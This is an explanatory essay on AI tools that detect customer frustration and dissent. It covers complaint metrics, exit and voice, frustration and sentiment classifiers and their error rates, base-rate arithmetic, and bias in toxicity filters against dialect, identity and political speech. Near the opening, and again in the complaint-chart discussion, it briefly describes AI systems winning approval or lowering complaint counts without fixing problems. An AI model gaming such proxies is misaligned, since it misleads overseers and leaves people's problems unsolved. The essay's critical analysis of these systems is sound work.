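# AI systems that treat dissatisfaction and dissent as a problem to manage

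## Complaint, exit and what an institution can do with them

Companies, employers and governments use software to find the people who are unhappy with them. A telephone company can sort incoming messages by how angry they sound, an employer can estimate which staff are about to resign, and a police force can search social media for opponents of a policy. The institution may then fix what upset these people, pay them to stay, stall them, watch them or shut them out. These responses are not new. Managers have long soothed or ignored complainants, and some states had psychiatrists declare dissidents mentally ill. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made finding and responding to unhappy people far cheaper. It also creates a new problem, because many AI systems learn from their users' approval and can win it without serving anyone better.

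Critics often call these systems suppressive. Suppression means reducing the expression or effect of discontent while leaving its cause in place. This definition leaves open whether suppression is justified in a given case. To outsiders, an institution that suppresses complaints can look much like one that resolves them.

### A recurring billing error

*Overbilled by $720?* (Chilsen, 2025) describes the case of Ms. C., a Chicago customer of the telecoms company AT&T whose modem needed replacing. The company sent her a hotspot instead, later sent a modem as well, and began billing her for both services. Her bill rose from $80 to $800. This happened several times over a year, and each time the company assured her that it had fixed the problem. She spent more than 50 hours on the phone before she turned to the Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group. A specialist there filed a complaint with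 AT&T, and within a day the company was fixing the error. This account comes from the group that won the case and doesn't include AT&T's side. Still, a company that counts open complaints could have recorded a success after each call that ended in an assurance, even though the problem had not been fixed.

A complaint like this can disappear from a company's figures in five ways. The company can correct the bill, and ideally the bills of other customers who received two devices by mistake.

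A company can also respond to a billing complaint by placating the customer with an apology or a credit and leaving the billing system as it was. *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints* (2026) reports earlier research in which companies that replied to complaints typically did better than companies that stayed silent, whatever the reply, because onlookers took any reply as a mark of respect and professionalism. This makes placating customers tempting, because a company can improve its reputation without correcting the bill.

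A third way is to make the complaint harder to file. *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes consumers trapped in automated chat loops and reports that US states are passing laws to guarantee access to a real person.

Customers may also give up. *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* (2025) reports that 43% of Americans' social media complaints got no result, up from 32% in 2022, and that 32% of customers named emotional stress as a direct result of trying to resolve a complaint. Many customers never complain at all. *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks*, an undated release about a vendor's consumer survey, reports that 29% tell the company about a bad experience and 30% tell no one, nine points more than in 2021. The vendor has an interest in such numbers, but their direction agrees with the other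 survey.

Finally, the customer can leave, and then the complaint goes with her.

All five look the same on a chart of monthly complaints, and an AI system rewarded for lowering the count would get the same reward for each. The count is a proxy for whether customers get correct bills, and it is reliable only as long as complaining stays easy. In England, the Housing Ombudsman's *Complaint Handling Code*, which social landlords have been legally required to follow since April 2024, forbids them to treat a high volume of complaints as a bad sign in itself and warns that a low volume may mean that residents are unable to complain.

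### Exit and voice

Ms. C. could let AT&T know that it was failing her by complaining or by cancelling. The economist Albert Hirschman called these "voice" and "exit". In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) he asked how a firm, a political party or a state in decline finds out in time to recover, and he argued that both voice and exit can warn it. They carry different information. A cancelled account would have shown AT&T that it had lost $80 a month, but only a complaint could show that it was charging one household for two devices. However, complaining takes time and effort, while leaving may take little of either if the customer has somewhere else to go.

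Exit and voice also affect each other. The customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and their complaints would have been the most effective. Hirschman had seen this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The shippers who might have fought for better trains moved their goods to the roads, and their departure did not hurt the railways' managers because the state covered the losses. But the possibility of exit also gives complaints some of their force, since managers can easily ignore someone who has no alternative. Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, keeps people from leaving long enough for complaints to have a chance. Hirschman thought managers would try to weaken both exit and voice, turning what should be feedback into a safety valve that lets members vent without changing anything.

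Airline passengers behave roughly as this account predicts. In *Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2021) studied 4 million tweets to or about US airlines and found that passengers complained more when service got worse, and that the increase was larger for airlines that operated a large share of the flights in a market. According to the Rotman School of Management, the same decline in punctuality brought about 50% more complaints where the airline was the passenger's dominant local carrier. Passengers there may complain more because they cannot easily switch airlines. They may also be more likely to expect an answer, since airlines replied more often where competition was limited. Gans and colleagues model this exchange of complaint and response as an informal bargain, which customer and firm keep because they expect to deal with each other again. Under either explanation,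 two airlines with equally late flights can receive quite different numbers of complaints.

It is harder to establish whether voice then changes anything. Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, studied 316 communities on the discussion site Reddit that had been through a public quarrel over their moderators, who are volunteers who set the rules and answer to almost nobody. They measured voice as the number of negative posts about moderators per day, and exit as the share of active users who stopped posting for at least three weeks. They also checked whether the community changed a rule or a moderator in the same period, usually about a month. For a typical community, their model gave a 22% chance of such a change with 0.10 negative posts a day and a 38% chance with 1.23. Exit made almost no difference, with a 32% chance of change where no active users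 left and a 33% chance where 2.2% of them did. Voice also had no greater effect when more people were leaving, which is the combination that makes a boycott work.

These are correlations, and they have the same problem as the complaint chart. An unpopular new rule can be the cause of complaints rather than a response to them, and Smith and Hill did not separate rules that addressed criticism from rules that suppressed it. Their data also leave out deleted posts and may count banned users as users who left. A moderator who deleted every critical post and banned every critic could therefore appear in the data to run a community with little voice and some exit. The study does support the narrower claim that moderators tend to act in the months when people criticise them openly and barely react when people leave.

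### From signal to feedback

Software that manages discontent works in four stages, and the billing case can serve to follow them.

The institution first detects a signal, such as an explicit complaint, a raised voice on a call, a late payment or a visit to the cancellation page. Software then labels the signal and usually scores it. A classifier, a program that assigns a label or the probability of one, might mark a message as a billing complaint. Sentiment analysis, which sorts text or speech by the feeling it appears to express, might mark it as angry. Another program might compute a churn score, an estimate of how likely the customer is to leave. A label that describes the company's mistake, such as "billing error", sends the case to somebody who can correct it, while one that describes the customer, such as "angry customer, likely to leave", sends it to somebody whose job is to calm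 her down.

An employee or the software then acts, by making a correction, offering a discount, sending a soothing message, moving the customer to a longer queue or closing her account. In the last stage, the outcome goes back into the system. If the company records only that the customer stopped calling, the software or its managers will learn to repeat whatever made her stop.

Complaints can also fail to get a faulty system corrected. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) traced what could happen to a citizen's complaint about an algorithm that a municipality uses. The municipality would pass the complaint to the relevant department, which would pass it to the citizen's caseworker. According to the documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. The study concluded that staff might handle complaints one at a time and never look at them together, in which case a systematic fault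 would stay hidden and nobody would ask the developers to correct it. The researchers inferred this failure from documents and interviews and did not observe it happening. The algorithm could keep making the same mistake even if every caseworker were patient and fair.

The Housing Ombudsman's code requires landlords to guard against this by looking beyond the individual complaint. A senior person must search the complaints for themes that point to a systemic cause. The landlord must also reply to a complaint once it knows the answer, even if work remains, and then keep tracking that work. Under a rule like that, Ms. C.'s case would have stayed open until the double billing stopped.

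### What automation changes

Employees can carry out all of these stages themselves, and for most of the history of complaint they did. Automation first changes what the stages cost the company. When a company kept a customer talking for 50 hours, it had to pay employees for much of that time, which gave it some reason to settle. A chatbot can take up just as much of her time at almost no cost to the company.

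The Reddit data came from an earlier project by Galen Weld and colleagues, in which a language model labelled the sentiment of posts that mentioned moderators in 8,988 communities. Few institutions would have paid people to read so many posts, but the low cost of using a model makes analysis on this scale possible. The model was right in 72.4% of test cases, which is good enough to compare communities but a weak basis for acting against any single author.

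Scale in turn lets an institution treat each person differently. A manager who has only a monthly complaint total can only decide how to treat complainants in general. A company that scores every customer can correct the bill of one who is likely to leave or has a large following, and send a patient one back to the queue. The people who would have pressed hardest to fix the problem for everyone then have less reason to do so, as happened when the Nigerian shippers switched to road transport.

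Most of this is invisible to the person concerned. Ms. C. at least knew she was on hold, but customers do not see their churn scores or the offers other people received, so they have little to object to. Publishing information about the system does not necessarily fix this. The municipality in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* listed its algorithm in a public register, but a staff member of a civil society organisation who read the entry still could not tell how the municipality would handle a complaint.

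### Service, authority and threat

Three different things can produce the same angry message. A person may be dissatisfied with a service, as when her bill is wrong and she wants it corrected. She may be expressing dissent, which is directed at those in authority or their policies, as when a tenant argues that the landlord's repairs policy is unjust and urges the neighbours to withhold rent. Or the message may contain a threat or abuse aimed at whoever reads it. A service complaint calls for fixing the problem. Dissent calls for a reasoned reply or a change of policy, or at least for leaving the dissenter alone, while a threat may call for protecting somebody.

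Software often fails to separate complaints from insults and threats, because tone is easier to measure than purpose. The Reddit classifier gave the same negative label to a request for clearer rules, an accusation of bias and a plain insult. Anger is also too common to serve as a warning of danger. *Reflections On The 2025 National Customer Rage Survey* reports that 77% of American customers had a problem in the past year, and of those, 64% felt rage and half raised their voice. A system that treated shouting as a threat would flag half the customers who had a problem. A single message can also contain both abuse and a valid complaint, as when a customer swears at an agent about a bill that really is wrong.

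An institution must detect discontent before it can answer it, so detection alone is not suppression. The Housing Ombudsman requires landlords to offer a resident who expresses dissatisfaction the choice to make a complaint, even if the resident never uses the word "complaint". Weld and colleagues assessed the mood of thousands of communities to study how people governed them. Whether an institution answers discontent or suppresses it depends on what it does after detecting it, and above all on whether the cause of the complaint remains.

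The code applies the same thinking to abuse. Landlords may restrict contact with a resident who behaves unacceptably, but they must be able to give evidence of their reasons, keep the restriction proportionate and review it regularly. The code's examples of acceptable grounds for refusing a complaint are that the problem is more than a year old, that the matter has gone to court, or that the landlord has already considered it. These examples do not include rudeness. A landlord that stops taking phone calls from a tenant who threatens staff limits that tenant's voice, perhaps rightly. If the landlord also stops work on the tenant's leaking roof, it has used the threat to get rid of the complaint.

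## How software detects dissatisfaction, and how often it errs

Companies detect dissatisfaction with tools ranging from a list of swear words to a language model that reads whole conversations. Every method misses some people who are unhappy and flags some who aren't. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of dissatisfied people the software finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A company can get perfect recall by flagging everybody, and near-perfect precision by flagging only customers who write "I am furious with you", so neither figure is very useful without the other.

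### Word lists

The simplest detector searches each message for words on a list. On 31 March 2026, the AI company Anthropic accidentally released about 512,000 lines of source code from Claude Code, its coding assistant. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that developers found such a detector in the code. It scans users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks", and then apparently logs that the user expressed negativity.

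The developer Alex Kim published an analysis, *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), on the day of the leak. He told Scientific American that the signal does not change the model's behaviour or its responses. He thought it measured the product's health by tracking whether frustration rises or falls between releases. He also thought the crude method was practical, since matching patterns costs almost nothing and having a language model read every message would be expensive. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed the signal's purpose on social media. Tangermann reports in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* that Cherny said his team puts the signal on a dashboard as one indication of whether people are having a good experience.

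A reader posted the pattern under Slashdot's *Claude Code Leak Reveals a 'Stealth' Mode for GenAI Code Contributions* (2026), and its errors are easy to predict from the wording. It includes "awful" and "horrible", so it would flag a user who writes "fix the awful formatting in this file" about her own work. One commenter noted that "wtf! It is working!" would count as negative. Another pointed out that the pattern misses frustration expressed in other languages, as well as frustration that is clear but polite.

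These errors may not matter much for a dashboard. If roughly the same share of frustrated users swears every month, a jump in swearing after a release suggests that the release made things worse, even though the pattern misses most of the frustration. The comparison is unreliable when the mix of users changes, for instance when many new customers write in Japanese. The count also doesn't show what went wrong. Anthropic's employees apparently get a fuller mood classifier, which Tangermann reports another developer, Rahat Chowdhury, found in the code. It prompts a frustrated employee to share the transcript and file a bug report, whereas the software only counts an ordinary user's message.

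Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, was more concerned in Scientific American that a company may gather such a signal for one reason and later use it elsewhere in the product, without its users expecting or agreeing to this. Older internet platforms did this when they used small behavioural cues to decide what people saw and how to categorise them. Kim's analysis contains no evidence that Anthropic has done so with the swearing count. Errors would be more serious if a company sorted its customers by this flag. A cheerful user who swears out of habit barely affects a monthly chart, but such a company would keep treating her as unhappy.

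Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, measured how much frustration a word list misses. They work for Telepathy Labs, whose automated system books appointments and routes callers to the right department. Three in-house experts marked each of 555 real conversations from one week of the system's use as frustrated or not. The researchers then compared the company's existing word list with several alternatives.

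| Method | Flags that were right | Frustrated conversations found |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 100% | 1% |
| Sentiment classifier, last message only | 51% | 58% |
| Sentiment classifier, whole conversation | 34% | 92% |
| Classifier using features of the dialogue | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation, no examples | 74% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, whole conversation, two examples | 92% | 66% |

Users were frustrated in about a third of the conversations, so a program that flagged every conversation would have had a precision of about 33%. The word list's perfect precision means little because, on these figures, it flagged only one or two conversations. Users of the service wrote about three words at a time and tended to show frustration by repeating themselves. In one conversation that a list of insults would miss, a user could only come after 6 p.m. because of work, and the system offered the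 next available slot anyway.

### Classifiers for text and voice

A sentiment classifier learns to mark messages as positive or negative from examples that people have labelled, so it can recognise "I give up" as negative without having those words on a list. In the booking data, though, only about half of its flags were right when it was given the customer's last message, and it flagged nearly everything when it was given the whole conversation. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues traced part of the problem to the booking system's own apologies, such as "I'm sorry", which made the conversation look negative whatever the customer felt. Classifiers that choose among emotions such as anger, fear and joy did no better. One found 4% of the frustrated conversations, and emotion classifiers also tended to react to "uh" and "ah".

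Sentiment is a poor guide to dissatisfaction, which depends on whether people got what they wanted and is only loosely connected to the tone of their words. Ms. C., whom AT&T billed for two devices, might have written "Wonderful, another modem", and a classifier could easily take this for praise. A polite customer who asks for the third time whether anyone has looked at her bill may use no negative words. Conversely, a man who writes that his mother has died and he needs to close her account uses sad words but may be happy with the service. Dialect also causes errors, because software trained on one community's writing can mistake another community's friendly swearing for hostility, a problem that toxicity scores share.

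A classifier can also learn to ignore dissatisfaction altogether. Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *CAUSE*, tested several programs on 851 dialogues with systems for tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants. Annotators had marked the user as satisfied in 811 of them. One program, built on the small language model BERT, scored 95.3% accuracy, the same as a program that labels every user satisfied. The researchers then had GPT-4 rewrite the system's last reply in each dialogue to reverse the user's likely reaction, and kept the 543 versions that human annotators confirmed. The user was dissatisfied in 524 of these, and BERT's accuracy fell to 3.5%. Giving the dissatisfied examples twenty times their original weight in training raised it only to 12.3%.

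Two openly available language models, given a few examples but no special training for the task, scored 74% and 80% on the original dialogues and 89% and 82% on the rewritten ones. They scored much lower than BERT on the original dialogues, even though they could detect unhappy users and BERT could not. A company that chooses a detector for its 95% accuracy may therefore get one that never detects an unhappy user.

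Voice-emotion software measures features of a call's sound, such as pitch, loudness, speed and pauses, and produces either an emotion label or a score for how agitated the speaker sounds. This can recover some of what a transcript loses, such as the flat voice in which someone says "wonderful". But agitation is easier to detect than its cause. An excited caller and a furious one may both speak fast and loudly, as may a caller who is hard of hearing or standing beside a busy road. The software can also miss dissatisfaction, because a customer who has given up may sound calm.

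### Language models that read the conversation

A large language model can use the full transcript and a written description of frustration to judge whether a customer is frustrated. In the Telepathy Labs test, GPT-4o found 96% of the frustrated conversations, and about three in four of its flags were right. Most of its advantage over the sentiment classifier came from context. With the whole conversation, it could detect when a customer repeated a request. When it was given only the last message, its overall score fell from 0.86 to 0.67, close to the sentiment classifier's.

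GPT-4o still tended to mistake repeated refusals for frustration, as did every other method, though a customer who turns down five appointment times in a row may simply be busy. Conversations of up to three turns gave it too little information. Its results also depended heavily on the instructions. Adding two worked examples raised its precision to 92%, but also raised the share of frustrated conversations it missed from 4% to 34%. A company could make that change in a few minutes and would then record much less customer frustration, even if its service had not improved.

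The human labels are uncertain too. Agreement among the three experts was 0.48, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their disagreements afterwards, but reasonable people differ on some of what counts as a software error.

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied the same approach to a much larger collection. They had GPT-4 look for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in each message of 148,715 multi-turn conversations between users and ChatGPT, taken from the public WildChat dataset. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. The researchers used the results to train other models and sorted dissatisfaction into nine categories. The shares below come from human annotators who labelled a sample of the conversations.

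| Category | What the user does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Asks for a new version, or keeps asking similar questions | 50.4% |
| Factual error | Points out a mistake or contradiction | 18.6% |
| Negative feedback | Expresses annoyance, frustration or anger | 9.6% |
| Style | Wants a different length, format or tone | 7.0% |
| Insufficient detail | Wants more specific or useful information | 5.5% |
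| Unrealistic expectation | Wants something the system cannot do and rejects alternatives | 4.8% |
| Ignored | Implies that the answer missed the request | 3.9% |
| No engagement | Does not respond to the system's questions or suggestions | 0.2% |
| Lower quality | Finds the service worse than before or than another tool | none |

Open anger accounts for less than a tenth of the total, which helps to explain why word lists find so little. Most of these categories describe what was wrong with the answer, so somebody could use them to correct it, but "unrealistic expectation" puts the fault on the user. A system that gave this label to a reasonable request would record a missing feature as a problem with the customer. The largest category is also the most ambiguous, since a person who asks for a new version may be unhappy with the first one or may just be editing.

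To check GPT-4's labels, Shi and colleagues had people annotate 50 conversations containing more than 500 messages. On dissatisfaction, GPT-4's agreement with the human labels was 0.50, close to the 0.54 agreement between the annotators themselves. When GPT-4 flagged a message as dissatisfied, it was right 83.3% of the time, but it found only 48.4% of the messages that people had labeled dissatisfied.

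### Asking the users themselves

All of these studies judge software by whether it agrees with outside readers, who see the same text as the software and may miss the same things. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used the users' own judgements instead. It took an existing collection of real ChatGPT dialogues in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them, and counted a user's message as dissatisfied if it came straight after a marked reply. Of the 824 messages, taken from 107 English dialogues, 17.8% were dissatisfied.

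The researchers tested whether software could pick out those messages from four kinds of input: the chatbot's reply alone, the user's message alone, the two together, or the user's message with her previous one. Some of the programs were ordinary classifiers. Others were anomaly detectors, which turned each input into a list of numbers and flagged any list unlike its neighbours. Each program's score was its precision averaged over every level of strictness, from flagging only the most suspicious message to flagging them all. Random guessing would score 17.8 and a perfect program 100.

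The best programs scored about 33. A small BERT model reached that score from the user's message alone and scored 32 from the chatbot's reply alone. GPT-5.1 scored about 26 with the user's message. That may understate its ability, because it answered only yes or no, and the measure favors programs that rank messages by how likely they are to signal dissatisfaction. It also never saw a whole conversation, which had helped GPT-4o so much in the booking data, so newer models with the full transcript may do better. Still, these results are far weaker than those of the studies with outside annotators, which suggests that much dissatisfaction barely shows in what people type next.

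In one example, a user asked for an Instagram biography for a watch shop, disliked the result and wrote "SHORTER". Another user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more", and marked the answer in between as dissatisfying. Some anomaly detectors improved considerably when they could compare a message with the user's previous one, because an abrupt change of style could suggest dissatisfaction. But this helped little with "5 more", which looks just like the message before it. The dataset also contains nearly identical messages that one person meant as a complaint and another did not.

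Comparing a message with the previous one helped the software detect dissatisfaction in English but gave no clear benefit in Polish, Spanish or Japanese. In one Polish dialogue, the user repeated a request almost word for word, leaving out the accents on some letters, and the software missed the dissatisfaction. In a Japanese dialogue, the user told the chatbot flatly that it had the wrong programme, but had not marked its answer as dissatisfying. Saito and colleagues had only 6 to 26 dialogues in each of these languages, so the differences may come partly from the small samples. The English set is also small, and messages from the same dialogue could appear in both training and testing.

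### People who say nothing

The best argument for detection is that complaints reveal so little of what goes wrong, since many unhappy customers never tell the company. Saito and colleagues met the same problem when preparing their data. They had to leave out 50 of 157 English dialogues, nearly a third, because the user had marked an answer as dissatisfying and then written nothing more to analyse. Software that reads users' replies could not have detected the dissatisfaction in those dialogues.

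Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often conversations with AI go wrong without the user showing it. They had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it flagged 62,557 as having gone wrong. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, so a company that relied on such signs would have missed them. In 12% the failure was visible, for example through a complaint or a correction, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

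This figure is hard to interpret because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message, so there was no reply in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the invisible share fell to 50%. The researchers also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the original requests. These models failed much less often, and the vast majority of their failures were again invisible. But each test was a single exchange and no user saw the new answer, so the results can't show whether users of newer models complain more. The labels also depend on AI judgement throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on the type of failure in 94% of cases, so the labels are consistent, but they could still be wrong.

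An invisible failure also doesn't always leave the user unhappy. In the most common pattern the user left, perhaps annoyed and perhaps with all she needed. In another, which Potts and Sudhof call the confidence trap, the chatbot gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepted it. That user may have been delighted, so detecting her mood would not help her, and somebody would have to check the answer. Passive signals are most useful for finding problems that users noticed but did not think worth reporting. If many users abandon a conversation at the same step, a company can examine that step without identifying any of them.

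### When the thing sought is rare

Because dissatisfaction is common, a smaller share of the software's detections are false alarms than when it searches, at the same error rates, for something rare, such as a real threat of violence.

Suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts contain a real threat. A classifier that is 95% sensitive catches 950 of the threats and misses 50. If it is also 95% specific, it wrongly flags 5% of the 999,000 harmless posts, or 49,950. Only 950 of its 50,900 flags, or 1.9%, are correct.

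The general rule follows from the same steps. Write *b* for the base rate, the share of posts that really belong to the category. Then:

precision = (sensitivity × *b*) ÷ [(sensitivity × *b*) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*)]

With an identical classifier and the same million posts, changing only the base rate gives very different results.

| Posts in the category | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
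|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (1 in 5) | 190,000 | 40,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 (1 in 100) | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 1,000 (1 in 1,000) | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |

A company that tests its software on a sample full of complaints will overestimate how accurate the software's flags are where complaints are rarer. Shi and colleagues' figures imply that about 30% of the messages in their human-checked sample expressed dissatisfaction, while GPT-4 flagged only 4.4% of the full collection. If dissatisfaction was much rarer in the full collection, fewer than 83.3% of those flags were right.

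For half of the threat classifier's flags to be right, its specificity would have to rise from 95% to about 99.9%. Adding a second check is often more practical. If another classifier with the same accuracy examined the flagged posts and made its errors independently, about 27% of the posts that both flagged would be real threats. But two programs that read the same text rarely err independently, since a joke that one mislabels as a threat may well be mislabeled by the other. Human reviewers have knowledge that the software lacks, but they would need about 850 hours to review the 50,900 flagged posts at a minute each.

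About 1 in 54 flagged posts contains a real threat, compared with 1 in 1,000 posts overall, which may justify having someone read a flagged post. The flag is a very poor reason to punish the person who wrote it, because about 53 of every 54 flagged posts contain no real threat.

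## How toxicity classifiers treat criticism and protest

Many websites decide which comments people see using a toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of how likely a message is to be seen as rude, hostile or abusive. Criticism of people in power is often rude, so a site that filters by this score will remove some criticism along with the abuse. How much criticism it removes depends on how people labelled the classifier's training examples and where the site sets its cut-off.

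### From annotators to a score

The best-documented toxicity classifier is Perspective API, a free service that the Google subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, some of them from the comment section of the New York Times. It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw plans to close it on 31 December because, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Its influence will last longer because researchers used its scores to filter language models' training data and then to grade those models.

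Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that will probably make someone leave the discussion. In Hirschman's terms, a toxic comment is one person's voice causing another's exit.

Jigsaw used human ratings to teach the software this concept. According to a copy of Perspective's documentation hosted by modsys, three to ten paid raters mark whether each comment is toxic, and the comment's label is the share who say yes, so six out of ten gives a label of 0.6. A model then learns to predict these labels from the text alone. It scores each new comment from 0 to 1 for toxicity, and separately for insults, profanity, threats and several other attributes.

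Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the raters' instructions did not match the published definition of toxicity. Under the definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave, but raters could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone. A rude remark about a minister could therefore count as toxic even if it was unlikely to make anyone leave.

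Raters also disagree with each other. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that, other things being equal, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. The odds were lower for people who regularly saw others being targeted, possibly because they had become used to it. A comment's toxicity label, such as 0.6, therefore depends partly on which ten people Jigsaw asked to rate it.

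It is also unclear what a score means. A user on GitHub quotes documentation under which a score of 0.8 means that eight out of ten people would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject this reading because Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a set of comments in which half were toxic, a proportion not found on any real forum. On a forum where toxic comments are rarer, a high score is more likely to be a false alarm.

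Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users version numbers. When researchers rescored a standard collection of test prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. A website could therefore start accepting comments it used to reject without changing its own rules.

### From a score to a missing post

A website that uses the score has to choose a threshold, and a lower one catches more abuse but also more harmless comments. The documentation suggests that social scientists studying harassment try 0.7 or 0.9, similar to typical thresholds for moderation. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes an add-on for comment sections that warns users and rejects comments scoring above a threshold, which is 0.8 by default.

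Sometimes no threshold works well. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test that compared Perspective's scores with human judgements of political incivility in congressional tweets. The highest F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1.

A site can remove a post that crosses the threshold, down-rank it so that fewer people see it, or warn the author before publication. The harm an error does depends partly on which response the site uses. An author who gets a mistaken warning can reword the post or, if the site allows it, publish it anyway. An author whose post is removed can complain if she notices. Down-ranking is the hardest to detect, because the post is still there and the author may conclude that nobody was interested.

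Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, originally advised against letting the software remove posts by itself because "the models make too many errors." It suggested using Perspective to help human moderators choose what to review. The Coral add-on's default setting goes against this advice.

### Errors by dialect and identity

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* how a classifier can penalise a dialect. They trained classifiers on two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, labelled by crowdworkers. They used vocabulary to estimate whether each tweet was in African American English or in English more typical of white users. The first classifier marked 46% of the inoffensive African American English tweets as offensive, against 9% of the inoffensive tweets in the other group. The second wrongly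 marked 26% as abusive, against 4.5%. Perspective had the same weakness at the time. It gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand the second sentence as harmless.

These error rates were calculated as if the crowdworkers' labels were correct, but the labels were part of the problem. Sap and colleagues asked new workers to judge 1,351 tweets. Without any information about dialect, the workers judged that African American English tweets could offend someone 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when they saw the dialect and to 30.1% when the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the workers who reported their race were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, their judgements depended on information that a classifier given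 only the text doesn't have.

Twitter was an important place for Black activism, so a filter with these error rates would have removed a disproportionate share of the protest there, even if it did not classify posts by their politics.

Words that name a group can have the same effect as dialect. In Jigsaw's early tests, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such errors to the training data, in which raters had labelled most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender as toxic, so the model learned to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. This particularly affects people who protest against discrimination, since they can hardly do so without naming the group that suffers it.

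Newer filters have not solved the problem. In *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024) tested Perspective, moderation services from Google and OpenAI, Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt, and Llama Guard, a language model adapted for moderation. They used about 544,000 short online texts and 24,000 longer ones, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. Using only texts that should have passed according to human labels or age ratings, they compared how often the systems wrongly flagged texts related to each of nine identity groups with how often they wrongly flagged texts overall.

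Most groups fared worse than average on at least some systems, including dominant groups such as men and white people. On the longer texts, OpenAI's service wrongly flagged text about men at five times its overall rate. Perspective did best, and its worst result was for short LGBT-related texts, whose typical score was 1.58 times the overall figure. Its developer, Jigsaw, had worked on this bias for years, which suggests that other developers could reduce it too. But a system that treats groups equally can still make many mistakes. Claude with the moderation prompt wrongly flagged about 60% of harmless short texts.

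For each system, Proebsting and colleagues also read 50 harmless short texts that the system had flagged or scored highly. They counted a text as political if it mentioned any political figure, system or ideology.

| System | Political texts among the 50 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 42 |
| Claude | 35 |
| Llama Guard | 26 |
| Google | 25 |
| Perspective | 6 |

These counts can't show that political posts are more likely to be flagged than other posts, because politics may have been just as common among the harmless texts that weren't flagged. Google's service has a category for politics, so a high score may mean only that the software recognised the subject. Such a score becomes an error when a website treats the subject as a violation.

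### Different models, different results

A website that replaces Perspective with another system may change what its users can say. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave seven systems the same 1.3 million artificial sentences. Most of the sentences combined "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, and many added a call to action. The rest were neutral or positive.

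The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 on Perspective to 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average was 0.42 on OpenAI's service and 0.94 on Mistral's. The systems agreed most about sexual orientation, race and gender, and less about education, class and interest groups such as animal rights activists. People who attack or defend a political movement may therefore get especially unpredictable results.

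The systems use different scales, so these gaps partly reflect different ways of scoring. OpenAI's service appeared to flag sentences that scored about 0.40 or higher, and Mistral's those that scored about 0.63 or higher. But different scales can't explain the results for positive sentences about "alt-right members", which averaged 0.96 on Mistral's service and 0.00 on GPT-4o. Mistral's service seems to have reacted to the group's name, while GPT-4o apparently gave more weight to what the sentence said about the group. These models date from 2024, and real posts are messier than the test sentences, so the gaps between current systems may be larger or smaller. A user's post may be removed because of the model the platform chose rather than because of its published rules.

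### What removal does to political discussion

Even a classifier that made no mistakes would change political discussion if people wrote more angrily about some subjects than others. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2026), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, measured this effect in 5 million American political tweets. A language model turned each tweet into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, so that tweets with similar meanings lie close together. The researchers compared the tweets' average position and their spread before and after removing the toxic ones.

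Removing every tweet that Perspective scored above 0.8 cut the total by 3% and changed the discussion about as much as deleting four of its 67 topics at random, which cut the total by 6%. Removing 3% of tweets at random had almost no effect. About 96% of the change was in the discussion's spread, which narrowed, while its centre barely moved. Losses were heaviest among tweets insulting politicians and were also heavy among tweets about racism, Donald Trump and Black Lives Matter. The effect persisted when the researchers adjusted for differences in toxicity, so the loss of swear words does not fully explain it.

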